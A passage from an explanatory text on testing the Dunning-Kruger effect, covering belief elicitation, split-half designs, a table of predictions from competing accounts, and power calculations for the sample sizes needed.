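Benoît and colleagues asked 74 students for that chance before an easy quiz. Each student named a probability, and a random number decided whether she was paid for her quiz result or for a lottery with that number as its odds. Under this rule, a student does best by stating her true belief. The average answer was 67%. Neither censoring nor correct truncation can produce that, so the students' answers had a general upward bias. Their beliefs may not have been biased, because people like to bet on themselves. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, this wish for control makes people state beliefs about themselves 18% higher than the ones they hold under this kind of rule. Dividing 67% by 1.18 gives about 57%, much closer to the rational figure. For the same purpose, Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked people for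 complete belief distributions over their rank. Benoît and colleagues count this study among the proper tests that found people placing themselves too high.

### Sorting on one set of questions and measuring on another

A researcher can avoid double-dipping by randomly splitting the questions in half, sorting people by their scores on one half, and asking them to estimate their scores on the other. Burson and colleagues used a split of this kind. Under their two equations, a group's average score on the second half equals its average ability, so every group should misestimate its raw score by the same amount, the common shift. If people also pull their estimates toward a typical score, the errors of the lowest and highest groups should differ from that shift by equal amounts in opposite directions. The boundary-only account predicts errors only for groups whose second-half scores are still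 near an end of the scale. The poor-insight account predicts that the weakest group will be further off than the strongest, even after the researcher subtracts the shift.

Several studies have done part of this. *Wise Up*, the dot-pointing study by McIntosh and colleagues, measured skill in one block of trials and self-assessment in the next, and also had people recall a dot's position after a delay. *Deconstructing The Unskilled-And-Unaware Problem* reduced measurement error to control for regression to the mean while testing the effect of feedback. In Benoît and colleagues' study, students took a five-question practice quiz before stating their chances on the main quiz, so researchers can sort them by practice score.

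| Practice score | Students | Average stated chance of being in the top half | Share who were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

Benoît and colleagues read this as support for Kruger and Dunning, because the weaker students did not know they were weaker. But all three groups gave almost the same answer, so the best group may have been right by coincidence, like the medical students who passed their resuscitation test.

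Each of these designs would benefit from a second level of difficulty. The most useful combination would have four versions of the test, with easy or hard core questions and with or without the extra questions that widen the scale. If the ends of the scale cause the errors, widening it will shrink them at both levels of difficulty. If everyone's self-estimates shift together depending on how hard the test feels, difficulty will move the whole line of self-estimates and widening will have no effect. If poor insight is the cause, the weakest group should judge their scores less accurately than the strongest even on the hard version. Burson and colleagues found the reverse on hard tests when people estimated their ranks.

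| Design | What to measure | Boundary-only | Noise-plus-bias | Poor insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add very easy and impossible questions | Error in estimated total score | Shrinks at both ends | Stays at both ends | Stays among the weakest |
| Score with open-ended points | Error in estimated points | Disappears on average | Line stays shallow | Weakest still overestimate |
| Ask for "one person in how many" | Estimated rank, on a logarithmic scale | Top group no longer too low | Same rank in other words | Same rank in other words |
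| Ask for a full set of probabilities | Peak and mean of the belief | Peak right, mean shifted | Both shifted together | Peak too high among the weakest |
| Sort on one half, estimate the other | Error on the second half | Only near the ends | Same shift for all, or symmetrical around it | Larger among the weakest |
| Repeat with harder questions | Estimated rank | Depends only on room | Whole line moves | Weakest remain least accurate |

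### How many people it takes

To compare the average errors of two equal groups, a researcher needs about

*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

people in each, where σ is the spread of the errors and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Censoring at the ends could add at most about 5 percentile points to the errors of the 1999 quartiles, and the largest spread that the published *t*-tests imply for them was 18. With those values, *n* is 203.

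Each group under comparison needs about 200 people. Testing whether the bottom quarter behaves differently on two forms therefore needs about 800 participants per form, or 1,600 in all. Kruger and Dunning's bottom quartiles had between 11 and 37 people. The Prague study had about 22 students in each feedback condition, so even with a spread of 18 points, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 15 points or more. The Prague students' errors in rank had spreads of between 15 and 36 points, and a spread of 36 raises the requirement from 200 to more than 800 per group.

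Testing the same people twice requires fewer participants. Krajč calculated that 33 students were enough to detect a change of one question when the changes had a standard deviation of two questions. By the same reasoning, detecting a 5-point change with a standard deviation of 18 points requires a little over 100 people. However, participants who see both versions of a test may work out what the researcher is looking for.

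The widened test in the invented class would need fewer people if students truncate their beliefs, because the predicted change is then 2.3 questions. With a spread of 5 questions, about 75 weak students per version would be enough. If students instead write 0 whenever their impression falls below it, the floor adds only 0.9 of a question on the short test, and the researcher would need about 500 per version. A null result is useful only if the sample is large enough to rule out the predicted effect. With 200 people per group and a spread of 18 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points, so a measured difference of zero would rule out a boundary effect of 5.
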